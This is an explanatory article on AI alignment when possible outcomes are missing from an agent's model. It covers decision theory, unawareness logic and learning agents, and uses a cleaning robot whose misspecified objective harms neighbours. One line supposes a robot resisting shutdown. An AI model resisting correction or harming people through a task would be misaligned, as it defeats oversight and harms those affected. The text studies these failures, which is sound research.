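# AI alignment methods when some possible outcomes are unknown

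## Outcomes that are missing from the list, not merely unlikely

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) defines AI alignment as making AI systems do what people want and keep doing it as they become more capable. Most alignment methods are mathematical. Each starts with a set of actions, outcomes, features of the world or whole models of it, and gives a rule for choosing that uses a function on that set. The set sometimes leaves out something that matters.

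Decision theorists use the term *unawareness* when an agent has not conceived of a possibility at all, as opposed to having considered it and judged it unlikely. *Preference-Based Unawareness* (Schipper, 2013) describes it as a "lack of conception rather than the lack of information". The difference matters in practice because an agent can assign probabilities and apply evidence only to possibilities already in its set.

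### A decision with an entry missing

The standard model of a decision, which goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage's 1954 work, is a table. *Decision-Theoretic Approaches to Non-Knowledge in Economics* (Svetlova and van Elst, 2014) describes it as having a row for each action and a column for each *state*, a full description of the world that determines the result of every available action. Each cell holds the *outcome*, the result of that row's action in that column's state. The agent gives every state a probability and every outcome a utility, a number for how good it is. The expected utility of an action is the sum, over all the states, of each state's probability times the utility of the action's outcome in that state. The agent takes the action with the highest expected utility.

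*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) explains several kinds of AI accident using a fictional office-cleaning robot. In a similar example with illustrative numbers, a robot can clean with water, which its designer values at 6, clean with solvent, valued at 9, or do nothing, valued at 0. It uses solvent. But solvent vapour has a 0.2 probability of harming people next door, which would reduce the value by 100, and nobody has put this outcome on the list.

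| Action | Value on the designer's list | No harm next door (0.8) | Harm next door (0.2) | Real expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Solvent | 9 | 9 | −91 | −11 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The real value of solvent is 9 − 0.2 × 100 = −11, so the robot picks the worst of its three actions, worse even than leaving the room dirty. The robot does the arithmetic correctly, but an unlisted harm counts as zero in the sum, so a gain of 3 over water outweighs it however large the harm is.

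Amodei and colleagues make the same point with the example of a vase in a robot's path. A designer who thinks of the vase beforehand can penalise the robot for knocking it over, but there are many other things it could damage, such as electrical sockets and walls, and it may not be feasible to identify them all and add a penalty for each. An objective that covers one aspect of a large environment may amount to indifference about everything else in it.

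### Unlikely, ruled out, or absent

Let H be the hypothesis that solvent vapour harms the neighbours one time in five, and suppose that H is true. A neighbour would complain of a headache after 20% of solvent cleanings if H were true, and after 2%, for unrelated reasons, if it were false.

If a robot's designer listed H and gave it a probability of 0.01, solvent is worth 9 − 0.01 × 20 = 8.8, and the robot still uses it. Suppose a neighbour then complains of a headache, which is ten times as likely if H is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating on evidence, multiplies the odds on H by ten. The probability of H rises to about 0.09, and the value of solvent falls to about 7.2. If the next cleaning brings another such complaint, the probability reaches 0.50, the value of solvent falls to about −1, and the robot switches to water. Two complaints are therefore enough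 to correct the designer's mistakenly low estimate.

Suppose the designer lists H but gives it probability zero. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability by a factor that depends on the evidence, and any factor times zero is zero. After a hundred complaints in a row, the robot still values solvent at 9 and treats each complaint as a coincidence that had a 2% chance of happening. *Dynamic awareness and zero probability beliefs* (Quiggin, 2016) proves that, under Bayes' rule, an event's probability can rise from zero only after the agent observes something it had also given probability zero. The rule then requires dividing by zero. *Beyond Uncertainty* (Steele and Stefánsson), a philosophical study of reasoning with unknown possibilities, leaves open what an agent should do in that case.

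A tiny positive probability is better than zero, but it can be nearly as hard to raise. Quiggin's bound is that an event's new probability cannot exceed its old probability divided by the prior probability of the evidence. If H starts at one in a billion and the robot sees something it expected one time in a thousand, the probability of H can rise to one in a million at most.

The robot in the original example has no H at all, so it assigns the vapour no probability, not even zero, and updating has nothing to multiply. If the robot registers complaints, it attributes them to the causes on its list. If it has no variable for complaints either, they don't affect its beliefs. Somebody has to change the list, because updating can't add the vapour to it.

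One might ask whether this really differs from probability zero, since both robots choose solvent and both value it at 9. For a single decision Quiggin grants that the two come to the same thing. Li (2008), in *A Note on Unawareness and Zero Probability*, gives the main reason for keeping them apart anyway. An agent that is unaware of an event is also unaware of its negation, whereas no agent can give probability zero to both, since the two must sum to one. An agent that rules out vapour harm would gladly bet against it. An agent that lacks the idea can't bet on either side. Li admits that this is hard to test, because offering someone the bet tells them about the event. (A 1998 theorem by Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini seems to show that ordinary models have no room for such an agent, though *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)* (2016) disputes its reach.)

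For engineering purposes, the plainer difference is that a zero in a table records somebody's judgement, which a reviewer can read and object to, while a missing row leaves the reviewer nothing to object to. In Li's example, which closely resembles the solvent one, most insurance companies in the 1970s did not know that lead-based paint harmed people, and compensation later ran to millions of dollars.

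Unawareness also differs from not knowing the probabilities. Svetlova and van Elst distinguish two lines of economics research on uncertainty. In one, the list of states is complete but the agent is unsure of the probabilities. It might think, for example, that a coin's chance of landing heads is between 45% and 55%. In the other, the list is missing some states. A robot that puts the probability of vapour harm between 0.05 and 0.4 is in the first situation, and it can plan for the worst figure in that range. A robot that is unaware of vapour harm can't do this.

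### Realizability

Machine learning theory has an assumption, called *realizability*, that rules out these failures. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) defines it to mean that the agent's prior gives the true environment at least some probability. The robot that gave H a probability of 0.01 satisfies this assumption, while the robot that gave H zero and the robot with no entry for H both violate it. Knowing that realizability fails is therefore not enough to tell whether an outcome is missing from the list. An agent can also violate realizability with every outcome listed. For example, all the robot's models might include vapour harm but put its rate at one in ten or one in three, when the true rate is neither.

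Some guarantees hold without the assumption. Demski and Garrabrant note that a Bayesian agent's predictions are never worse than those of any model in its prior by more than a fixed amount, which depends on that model's initial weight. This is little help to the robot, since every model in its prior omits the vapour. They also note that probabilities may swing back and forth forever, estimates of averages may be arbitrarily bad, and the agent may get causes wrong.

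*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) adds confidently wrong conclusions to the list. The robot can easily reach one. If it has only two explanations for headaches, coincidence and the building's flickering lights, a long run of complaints will make it nearly certain that the lights are the cause.

Exploration doesn't solve the problem either. According to *Unintended Consequences* (2026), an agent in the ordinary kind of model uses its current beliefs to judge the value of exploring, and acts as though the true model were certainly among those it considers. No model on the robot's list predicts that sampling the air next door would teach it anything, so it never does.

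Designers of safe agents still assume that the true environment is in the agent's mixture of models. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026), for example, describes an agent that hands control to a trusted mentor when its prospects look poor, but the construction relies on this assumption. The assumption, called realizability, requires an agent more expressive than its environment, as *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) points out, and it fails once the environment contains other agents as powerful as the learner. It might be adequate for a robot alone in a warehouse, but probably not for one in a building full of people.

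### Missing outcomes, missing distinctions, missing actions

An agent's list of possibilities can grow by *expansion* or by *refinement*. Steele and Stefánsson illustrate both with a tenant who is deciding whether to rent or buy, and who has considered only whether the landlord will raise the rent. The list expands when the tenant realises that the landlord might sell the flat, a new possibility that is incompatible with all the old ones. Later the tenant hears that interest rates may rise. This refines the list by splitting every old possibility into one with higher rates and one without. Quiggin formally defines the same distinction. A refined list divides the same possibilities more finely, while an expanded list adds new ones and agrees with the old list where the two overlap.

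The solvent could lead to either an expansion or a refinement of the robot's list. If the list contains "room clean" and "room still dirty", and the solvent dissolves the floor, then adding "floor ruined" is an expansion. Harm to the neighbours is harder to classify. If "room clean" applies whether or not the neighbours are well, the discovery splits it into "clean, neighbours well" and "clean, neighbours ill", which is a refinement. If the list-maker assumed that "room clean" included the neighbours being well, then adding "clean, neighbours ill" is an expansion. Steele and Stefánsson notice the same ambiguity in their example of a conservationist who releases a moth to eat an invasive cactus without considering that the moth could become a pest. The right description depends on the list-maker's assumptions, which list-makers rarely write down.

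Missing distinctions can lead a robot to choose worse actions even when its averages are right. Suppose the vapour reaches the neighbours only when a shared vent is open, which happens one day in five. A robot that knows the overall rate of harm but can't tell the days apart correctly values solvent at an average of −11 a day, so it always uses water, for 6 a day. If it could tell the days apart, it would use solvent when the vent is closed and water when it is open, for an average of 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 6 = 8.4 a day.

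The missing item may also be an action. Perhaps the robot could close the vent first, but nobody gave it that option. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) describes a real case from Boston, where seagulls standing in the road stopped self-driving cars. The cars had a sensible rule against running into obstacles, but lacked the knowledge that they could edge forward to startle the birds, which the developers later added. The gap delayed the cars but harmed nobody. This is typical of a missing action, since the agent usually just loses an opportunity, but the gap is dangerous when the missing action is the only safe one.

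### Who is unaware

In practice, at least three parties each have their own list of possible outcomes: the designer who builds the agent, the overseer who can judge, correct or stop it, and the agent itself. An outcome missing from one list may be on another, and the remedy depends on whose list it is missing from.

If the overseer knows about the vapour and the robot does not, feedback can convey the information. But Saisubramanian and colleagues warn that feedback is expensive to collect, that it may be late or biased, and that the person and the machine may represent the world differently. If the robot has no variable for the flat next door, a penalty for harming the neighbours can only attach to something it does represent, such as "used solvent". The robot then avoids solvent on the safe days too.

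The reverse can happen with systems that learn their own models of the world. Such a robot might predict the vapour's path quite accurately and still use solvent, because its designer wrote an objective with no term for neighbours. The harm is on the robot's list of possible outcomes, but it doesn't affect the robot's choice. More knowledge or capability will help the robot predict the harm in greater detail without giving it a reason to avoid that harm.

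Sometimes an outcome is on nobody's list. In 2015 a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea latched on to the hair of a woman napping on the floor, and firefighters had to free her. Sleeping on the floor is common there, as Crowe (2015) notes in *Fire Department Rescues Woman Attacked by Robot Vacuum*. According to Saisubramanian and colleagues, the machine mistook her hair for dust, and the problem came to light only after deployment in Asia. Many people could have told the designers about floor sleeping if asked.

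Robots that keep learning after they leave the factory add to the outcomes missing from the list. *Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) argues that their designers face "unknowns" as well as uncertainties, since they can't tell what the robots will learn, what people will use them for, or how the robots will change the places they work in. Part of alignment's appeal, according to the paper, is that a robot with the right values should act acceptably even in situations that nobody foresaw. The paper concludes that full alignment is impossible and that designers should aim to keep the remaining failures rare and minor. It also objects to testing robots in imagined scenarios because nobody knows how probable those scenarios are. But an imagined scenario is already on the list, so this objection blurs the difference between outcomes whose probability is unknown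 and outcomes that nobody has imagined, which are the harder problem.

Every example of this kind, including the solvent, is described by an outside observer who knows about the outcome the agent is missing. Here the figures 0.2 and 100 come from that observer. The robot doesn't know about the vapour, so it can't calculate the −11. According to *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (2019), which works from the agent's point of view instead, models of unawareness in logic and game theory generally take the omniscient view.

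### Four questions for any method

The main alignment methods respond to the gap in very different ways, and some of them were not designed with it in mind:

- Agents that discover new actions and concepts begin with a partial list and extend it through exploration or expert advice.
- Corrigible agents accept correction or shutdown from an overseer without resisting.
- Quantilizers pick at random from the best-ranked fraction of a trusted distribution over actions, and related methods penalise straying from trusted behaviour.
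- Inverse reward design treats the objective that the designer wrote as evidence about the objective the designer meant.
- Impact penalties subtract from the agent's reward in proportion to how much it changes the world.
- Catch-all methods reserve a place for outcomes that nobody has yet described.
- Worst-case planning ranks actions by how badly they could turn out across many models of the world.
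- Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains language models on people's judgments of their answers.

The same four questions apply to each:

1. On what set does the method define its central function?
2. Who supplies that set?
3. What happens to an item outside it?
4. Does anything signal the gap?

Plain expected-utility maximisation, the method the cleaning robot uses, is a baseline. Its utility function covers only the outcomes the designer supplies, so a missing outcome adds nothing to the expected utility. The method also gives no signal that an outcome is missing. Even if the neighbours complain about the vapour every day, the robot still calculates 9 for solvent, the same as if the vapour were harmless.

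## Why standard models of belief have no room for unawareness, 1954 to 2006

### Savage's small worlds

In the revised edition of his 1954 book *Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) calls the actions in the standard decision table "acts" and the outcomes "consequences". In his theory, the decision-maker has the full list of acts, states and consequences from the start.

Savage's example is a cook who has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth egg that may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. If the cook also doesn't know whether one rotten egg spoils a six-egg omelette, Savage replies that there are four states, one for each combination of whether the egg is rotten and whether a rotten egg would spoil the omelette. Adding states in this way works only for questions that somebody has thought to ask, although Savage thought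 it worked in complete generality.

Taken to its limit, the method requires a person to choose one policy for their whole life after considering every possible state. Savage calls this "utterly ridiculous" and adds that nobody could plan a picnic or play chess that way. People instead consider only a "small world" that they can survey completely. Savage could give no criteria for choosing a small world. He left the choice to judgement and experience, and noted that people largely agree in practice.

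Savage described when a small world can harmlessly stand in for the larger "grand world". A small world should ignore some distinctions between states without leaving any states out. For example, "the brown egg is rotten" is one state of a world containing only that egg, but it corresponds to 2,048 states of a world containing that egg and eleven others. A consequence in the small world is also a gamble in the grand world. The value of buying a convertible, for instance, depends on whether the buyer ever takes a holiday in a warm place. Savage calls a small world a *microcosm* if its probabilities and utilities agree with those of the grand world, so that the utility of each small-world consequence equals its expected utility in the grand world.

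The cleaning robot's table fails this test. A microcosm could ignore whether there is harm next door, but solvent's value would then have to be −11, the average over both cases, and in the designer's table it is 9. A designer who has never thought of the vapour can't run the test, because it requires the grand world's numbers.

The economist Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, gives another reason for restricting Savage's theory to small worlds. Savage's axioms require only that a person's decisions be consistent with each other. To achieve this, the person imagines every piece of evidence that might arrive, asks what they would then believe, and revises their answers until they are consistent. This is feasible only in a small world. Binmore complains that modern Bayesians apply the theory everywhere, including to science, where nobody can guess which state spaces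 will look reasonable later.

### Knowledge and unawareness as operators

Economists later asked whether a single state space could at least describe an agent who is unaware of something. Let Ω be the set of all states. An event E is the set of states in which it happens, and ¬E is the set of all other states. For each state, the model specifies which states the agent considers possible when that state is the true one. The agent *knows* E if E happens in every state the agent considers possible. The set of states in which the agent knows E, written K(E), is itself an event, so the agent may or may not know it.

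*Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) uses a Sherlock Holmes story to show why such models seemed able to represent unawareness. In state a, there is a human intruder and the dog barks. In state b, there is a canine intruder and the cat howls. In state c, there is no intruder and both animals are quiet. Watson understands a bark or a howl but draws no conclusion from silence, so in c he still considers all three states possible. He therefore doesn't know in c that there is a human intruder. He also doesn't know that he doesn't know this, because he would know it in state a, which he hasn't ruled out. He lacks knowledge of his ignorance at every further level too, which looks like unawareness.

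Let U(E) be the set of states in which the agent is unaware of E, and suppose that being unaware of E means not knowing E, not knowing that one does not know it, and so on at every level. Watson is then unaware of a human intruder only in state c, so the event that he is unaware of one is {c}. But the same definition makes him aware of {c}, and therefore aware of the event that he is unaware of a human intruder. Dekel and colleagues accept that people may know they are missing something, but find it absurd that people should be aware of exactly what they are missing.

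### The theorem

The theorem doesn't depend on how one defines U. It uses four assumptions, which should hold for every event E:

- **Plausibility:** U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K(¬K(E)). An agent unaware of E doesn't know E, and doesn't know that it doesn't know E.
- **KU introspection:** K(U(E)) = ∅. An agent never knows that it is unaware of the specific event E.
- **AU introspection:** U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)). An agent unaware of E is also unaware of being unaware of E.
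- **Necessitation:** K(Ω) = Ω. An agent always knows whatever is true in every state.

(The symbol ⊆ means that every state in the first set is also in the second, ∩ picks out the states that two sets share, and ∅ is the empty set.)

The proof takes four steps:

1. By AU introspection, U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)).
2. Plausibility holds for every event, so it holds for the event U(E). This gives U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(U(E))).
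3. By KU introspection K(U(E)) is empty, so its complement ¬K(U(E)) is the whole of Ω. The right-hand side of step 2 is therefore ¬K(Ω).
4. By necessitation K(Ω) is the whole of Ω, so ¬K(Ω) is empty.

U(E) is therefore empty, so there is no state in which the agent is unaware of E. Suppose, for example, that the robot is unaware of vapour harm. Then it can't know that the statement "the robot doesn't know that it is unaware of vapour harm" is true. But that statement is true in every state, and the robot knows everything that is true in every state, so the assumption leads to a contradiction.

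Dropping necessitation isn't enough to make room for unawareness. It is the obvious assumption to drop, because an agent without the idea of vapour can hardly know that vapour either harms the neighbours or doesn't. But Dekel and colleagues show that if an agent knows whatever follows from what it knows, being unaware of even one thing leaves it knowing nothing. They also try a weaker requirement, that an agent aware of a statement knows trivial truths about it, such as "if it is so, it is so". With the other three assumptions, this makes an agent unaware of one thing unaware of everything.

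Replacing knowledge with probability does not help either. Schipper (2014), in *Awareness*, points out that necessitation also holds for probabilistic belief, since the whole state space always has probability one. A Bayesian agent is in the same position as Watson if the other three assumptions also hold for its beliefs.

### Two jobs for one set of states

Dekel and colleagues trace the result to two features of standard models. Every statement is either true or false in every state, and the agent's attitude to a statement depends only on the set of states in which it is true. They think it most natural to give up the first. A standard model uses the same states for the analyst's description of the world and the agent's. But if the agent is unaware of vapour, its own states should leave vapour out, so "vapour harms the neighbours" is neither true nor false in them.

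The computer scientists Fagin and Halpern had already given up the other feature in 1988. In their *awareness structures*, each state has a list of the sentences that the agent is aware of, so the agent can be aware of only one of two sentences that are true in the same states. Schipper praises this approach's flexibility but objects to its "implicit knowledge", which is like saying that Isaac Newton knew the theory of relativity without being aware of it.

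### A lattice of state spaces

*Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004; journal version 2006) replaces the single state space with several, each with its own vocabulary. The spaces form a *lattice*, an ordering in which any two spaces have a least rich space at least as rich as both and a richest space at most as rich as both. A *projection* maps each state of a richer space to the state of a poorer space that is left after deleting the extra vocabulary.

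Two spaces are enough for the robot. The poor space has two states, (clean) and (dirty). The rich space also describes the neighbours, so it has four. Deleting the neighbours from (clean, harm) or (clean, no harm) leaves (clean). An event consists of some states in one space together with all the richer states that project to them:

| Event | States in the rich space | States in the poor space |
|---|---|---|
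| Room clean | (clean, harm), (clean, no harm) | (clean) |
| Room dirty | (dirty, harm), (dirty, no harm) | (dirty) |
| Harm next door | (clean, harm), (dirty, harm) | none |
| No harm next door | (clean, no harm), (dirty, no harm) | none |

The poor states belong neither to "harm next door" nor to its negation. This is impossible in a standard model, because an event and its negation together include every state.

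Suppose the true state is (clean, harm), and the robot can see that the room is clean but has no concept of the neighbours. The only state it considers possible is (clean), in the poor space. This state is in the event "room clean", so the robot knows that the room is clean. The state is in neither "harm" nor "no harm", so the robot knows neither that there is harm nor that there isn't. "The robot doesn't know that there is harm" is also an event that only the rich vocabulary can describe, so the robot doesn't know that either. Heifetz and colleagues define unawareness of an event as not knowing it and not knowing that one doesn't know it.

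A robot that had the concept of vapour harm but no evidence about it would consider both (clean, harm) and (clean, no harm) possible. It would know that it didn't know whether there was harm.

The 1998 proof now fails at the end. "The robot doesn't know that it is unaware of harm" is true in all four rich states but in neither poor one. The robot still knows whatever is true in every state of both spaces, but this statement isn't, and the robot doesn't know it. The chain of steps ends with U(E) ⊆ U(E), which is trivially true.

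The model can also represent several agents at once. At (clean, harm), an overseer who has heard of the vapour considers rich states possible, and in each of them the states the robot considers possible lie in the poor space. So the overseer knows that the robot is unaware of the vapour, while the robot can't consider whether it is. Schipper (2014), in *Unawareness*, notes that the analyst's model contains each agent's model. Here the robot's model is the poor space alone.

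*Do You Know What I Mean?* (2025) describes agents by their languages instead of their state spaces. The two descriptions are equivalent for a single agent whose awareness never changes. The paper argues that when agents differ in awareness, as the overseer and the robot do, translating between their languages is easier than mapping between their state spaces.

### Does the theorem show what its title claims?

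Fritz and Lederman (2015), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, argue that Dekel and colleagues' impossibility result doesn't rule out standard models of unawareness. Some states in a model represent situations the analyst wants to describe, and others only specify what the agent knows. Dekel and colleagues accept this distinction and let ordinary logic fail in the second kind of state. Fritz and Lederman ask why the assumptions about unawareness should hold in those states, when the arguments for these assumptions concern only the first kind.

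They also argue that one of the assumptions has to fail in some state. An unaware agent doesn't know that it doesn't know that it is unaware. These models represent a failure to know something by including a state in which that thing is false. So there must be a state in which the agent does know that it is unaware, which violates KU introspection. Fritz and Lederman build a standard model with three states, one of which represents a real situation. In that state, the agent is unaware of an event and all of the 1998 assumptions hold. KU introspection fails in only one of the other two states.

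They then prove a different impossibility result, whose assumptions need to hold only in real situations. Suppose an agent aware of an event is also aware of its negation, and an agent aware of "E and F" is aware of both E and F. Any event E is the same set of states as "E and Ω", where Ω is the set of all states, so an agent aware of E is aware of Ω. It is then also aware of Ω's negation, the empty set. The empty set is the same as "the empty set and F" for any event F, so the agent is aware of every event.

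Fritz and Lederman avoid the problem by rejecting the assumption about "E and F" for some kinds of awareness. They distinguish attending to something, having the concepts to think about it, and being able to process it. A detective who overlooks the dog's silence has the concepts but isn't attending to it, while the robot without a variable for the neighbours lacks the concepts to think about them.

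Holliday (2024), in *A partial-state space model of unawareness*, uses an example from game theory to argue against the assumption that awareness of an event doesn't depend on how the event is described. Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, so "the players reach a Nash equilibrium" is the same event as "they reach a Nash equilibrium and a correlated equilibrium". Someone who has never heard of correlated equilibria can understand the first description but not the second. A set of states can't represent this difference, because it doesn't record which concepts a description uses.

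Holliday uses the same point against plausibility. If nobody can ever know F, then "the agent doesn't know F" is true in every state, so as an event it is Ω, which every agent knows. Plausibility then implies that every agent is aware of every unknowable event, which is hard to believe. Holliday therefore keeps the requirement that an agent unaware of E doesn't know E, but makes an exception to the requirement that it also doesn't know that it doesn't know E. The exception applies when "the agent doesn't know E" is true in every state. This change makes unawareness possible even if the other 1998 assumptions are kept.

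Holliday's model uses partial states, which can leave a question open until a more detailed state settles it. In the Watson example there are three states: one in which the dog barks, one in which it doesn't, and one that leaves this open. Events in this model obey the ordinary algebra of "and", "or" and "not", unlike events in the lattice. There, "the room is clean, and either it is clean or there is harm next door" is a different event from "the room is clean", because it needs a richer vocabulary. Whether that is a defect depends on whether one wants to model events or the words that describe them.

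Holliday also has a more practical objection to how Heifetz and colleagues define unawareness. Suppose the robot wrongly believes it knows that flickering lights cause the neighbours' headaches. It doesn't know this, because the claim is false, and it doesn't know that it doesn't know. By their definition, the robot is therefore unaware of the explanation it believes. Holliday's separate treatment of awareness seems better for an agent that can be confidently wrong.

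### An agent with one fixed state space

An artificial agent that plans over one fixed state space uses that space as its own view of what could happen. If an event is missing from the space, the agent can't represent the event or its own unawareness of it, and its probabilities still add up to one. A designer can't fix this by adding a variable for "unaware of vapour harm", because a designer who knew enough to add it could list that harm as a possible outcome.

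Fritz and Lederman's single state space and Holliday's partial states, both replies to the theorem, are tools for an analyst who already knows what the agent is missing. The lattice has the same limitation, because someone has to supply the rich space, and the model contains no procedure that a robot in the poor space could use to find it.

The theorem, however, concerns only unawareness of specific events. An agent could still know that its list of events is incomplete, without knowing what is missing, and act more cautiously. The theorem also describes an agent at a single moment, so a program can later replace its state space with a larger one, as learning agents with growing models do, though it then needs a rule for revising its beliefs. And an overseer who hears the neighbours complain can switch the robot off without first teaching it about vapour, as long as the robot doesn't resist.

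## Agents that discover new actions and new concepts, from 2010

A robot whose model leaves out the vapour can't deduce that the vapour exists, but it can discover it by accident or be told about it. Since 2010, computer scientists have designed learning agents that add new actions and concepts to their models in these ways.

Most of these agents use a *Markov decision process* (MDP), the standard model of an agent that acts repeatedly. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability of moving from each state to each other state under each action, and a reward for each move. The probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. In *reinforcement learning*, the agent tries actions and records what follows, looking for a policy that earns a high reward. It usually starts without knowing the probabilities or rewards, but it knows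 the full list of actions.

### Searching for unknown actions

Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2010), in *MDPs with Unawareness*, dropped the assumption that the agent starts with a full list of states and actions. They thought that unknown states caused no major difficulty, because an agent that reaches a new state can add it to the list. An agent can't discover new actions this way, so they added a special *explore* move, which leaves the state unchanged but may reveal an action that the agent didn't know it had. A chess player, for example, explores by thinking. The agent has to realise that it may be missing actions, or it would have no reason to explore.

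Let D(t) be the probability that the agent finds a new action on attempt t, given that exactly one action remains to be found and all earlier attempts have failed. Halpern and colleagues proved that if the sum D(1) + D(2) + D(3) + … is infinite, the agent can learn to act near-optimally. If the sum is finite and no single attempt is certain to succeed, no algorithm can guarantee near-optimal behavior, even for an agent that knows how many actions exist and the reward from the best one.

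The sum matters because the probability that the first t attempts all fail is (1 − D(1)) × (1 − D(2)) × … × (1 − D(t)). Since 1 − x is never more than e^(−x), this product is at most e^(−sum), so the probability of failure shrinks to zero if the sum grows without limit. If the sum is finite, the probability levels off above zero, and the agent may search forever without success.

Suppose the cleaning robot knows how to use water, which is worth 6, but is unaware of the action of closing the vent and then using solvent, which is worth 9.

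| D(t) | Sum of all the D(t) | Probability that 99 attempts fail | Probability that the search never succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/(t + 1)² | about 0.64 | 0.505 | 0.5 |
| 1/(t + 1) | infinite | 0.01 | 0 |
| 1/10 every time | infinite | 0.00003 | 0 |

The first row uses an example from Halpern and colleagues. The robot has at best an even chance of ever discovering the vent trick, so no policy has an expected reward above 7.5. In the other rows, the speed of the search depends on how fast the sum grows. A constant D(t) is realistic when the agent tests possible actions at random from a finite set, as it could with a helicopter's controls.

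Their algorithm, URMAX, assumes that any action it hasn't yet tried often enough gives the maximum reward, so it tries every action it has found. It stops exploring in a state once the sum of the D(t) is large enough to make a missed action unlikely. URMAX doesn't require the number of actions, but it does require the values of D(t), so someone has to estimate how hard it is to discover an action that nobody has described.

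URMAX is also a poor fit for dangerous settings. "Near-optimal" refers to average reward over a long run, and a finite number of harmful experiments has a negligible effect on that average if the run is long enough. The robot would try solvent many times before settling on a policy.

Unknown states may also be more harmful than Halpern and colleagues supposed. In *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) designed an agent that gives each newly found state the average value of the states it already knows, then learns as usual. They proved that its total shortfall from the best policy grows roughly as the square root of the number of episodes, so the average shortfall per episode shrinks towards zero.

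The proof relies on a "homeland condition", under which unknown states are, with high probability, worth no more than the average known state. This keeps the agent from undervaluing a good state but doesn't protect it from a terrible one. If the robot's known states are worth 5 on average, it also initially values "neighbours ill" at 5, and has to make the neighbours ill to learn otherwise. The proof also assumes that any action can lead from any state to any other, so the robot couldn't avoid the hazard entirely even if it knew about it.

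### Asking an expert

Innes and Lascarides, in *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness*, let the agent ask for help. Their agent describes a state by a set of variables, such as whether it is raining. It starts with only some of the variables and actions, and can't observe a variable it is unaware of. An expert who knows the complete MDP watches it learn:

1. The agent follows its current best policy, with an occasional random action, and records the result.
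2. If no reward function of the variables it knows fits all the rewards so far, it asks the expert for another variable that affects the reward.
3. If the agent has been doing badly enough, the expert names an action that would have been better in the last step. The agent may never have heard of this action.
4. If the advice contradicts earlier advice about what looks like the same state, the agent asks which variable differed between the two occasions.
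5. The agent adds whatever it has learned about to its model and recalculates its policy.

The cleaning robot could discover the vent through step 4. One day, the expert tells it that water would have been better than solvent, and another day the expert tells it the opposite. The two days look identical to a robot with no variable for the vent, so it asks what was different. Once it knows about the vent, it can use solvent only when the vent is closed.

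When the agent adds a variable, it has no record of that variable's past values. It discards its old counts but keeps the relative probabilities of its old models, much as in the rule called reverse Bayesianism. It also assigns some probability to models in which the new variable matters. It doesn't change its value estimates, which amounts to assuming that the new variable makes no difference until experience shows otherwise.

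Innes and Lascarides tested the agent on two standard problems. In the smaller one, a robot fetches coffee and gets wet if it goes out in the rain without an umbrella. This problem has 256 combinations of state and action, and the agent began with one of six variables and one of four actions. In the larger one, a factory agent shapes, paints and joins parts. This problem has 774,144 combinations, and the agent began with one of 14 variables and four of 14 actions. The agent learned the best policy in both problems. A version that reset its model after every discovery also learned the best policy, but more slowly. When the expert was more tolerant of mistakes, the coffee robot usually never learned that it could pick up an umbrella, because its policy was already good enough that the expert didn't interrupt.

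The agent's shortfall is guaranteed to eventually fall within the expert's tolerance, whatever the agent was unaware of at the start, as long as every variable matters to the best policy. But the expert has to be infallible and know everything relevant, so the method replaces the agent's incomplete list with the expert's complete one. If the expert doesn't know about the vapour either, the robot may still notice that something is missing, because identical-looking days would bring a reward of 9 on some days and −91 on others, which no function of its variables can fit. It would ask for the missing variable, and the expert would have no answer. If the reward is 9 every day because the designer left out the neighbours, the robot has no sign that anything is missing.

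### Finding missing concepts without an expert

Some recent systems discover distinctions they were missing. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. The player sees only pixels and rewards, and later levels can introduce new objects and rules. *OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) describes a system for these games built around a language model. The system keeps notes in English about what the objects are and how they might behave, and it writes a Python program that predicts the result of each action. When a prediction fails, it revises the program.

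The system also keeps a table of what happened each time it took a given action on a given type of object. The games are deterministic, so if an entry has different results, the system must be treating two different situations as one. It then looks for a property that separates them and experiments further.

On the 25 public games, the system raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 1.5% to 78.4% and GPT-5.5's from 0.5% to 84.3%. The score measures how efficiently a player completes levels compared with humans. Without the table, the Claude version scored 58.2%. Courtis and colleagues examined nine games in which the versions with and without the table progressed different distances. The full system discovered 920 distinct effects and the reduced one 449. Both could model over 96% of the effects they had seen, so the reduced version failed mostly because it didn't try enough things.

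The same test would be harder to use in a building, where a headache after one in five solvent cleanings could be due to a missing variable or to chance. Courtis and colleagues limit their results to deterministic games, and point out that a program that agrees with past observations may still be wrong about objects the system has never visited. The game also supplies the reward, so the system can check its guesses about the goal against a score that already reflects everything that matters in the game.

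*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) endorses an argument by Lehman and colleagues that the axioms of Markov decision processes exclude unknown unknowns. It recommends adding an open-ended search for novelty, similar to biological evolution, to generate new objectives as well as new solutions. The designer of a cleaning robot would want the new solutions, but would probably want the robot to keep its old objective.

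### When the goal belongs to the old model

Keeping the old objective can be difficult because it may not make sense in the new model. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent that must keep a region at a certain temperature, which its designer has defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms, and its utility function is then undefined. De Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis*, where an agent's *ontology* is its model of what exists and how it behaves.

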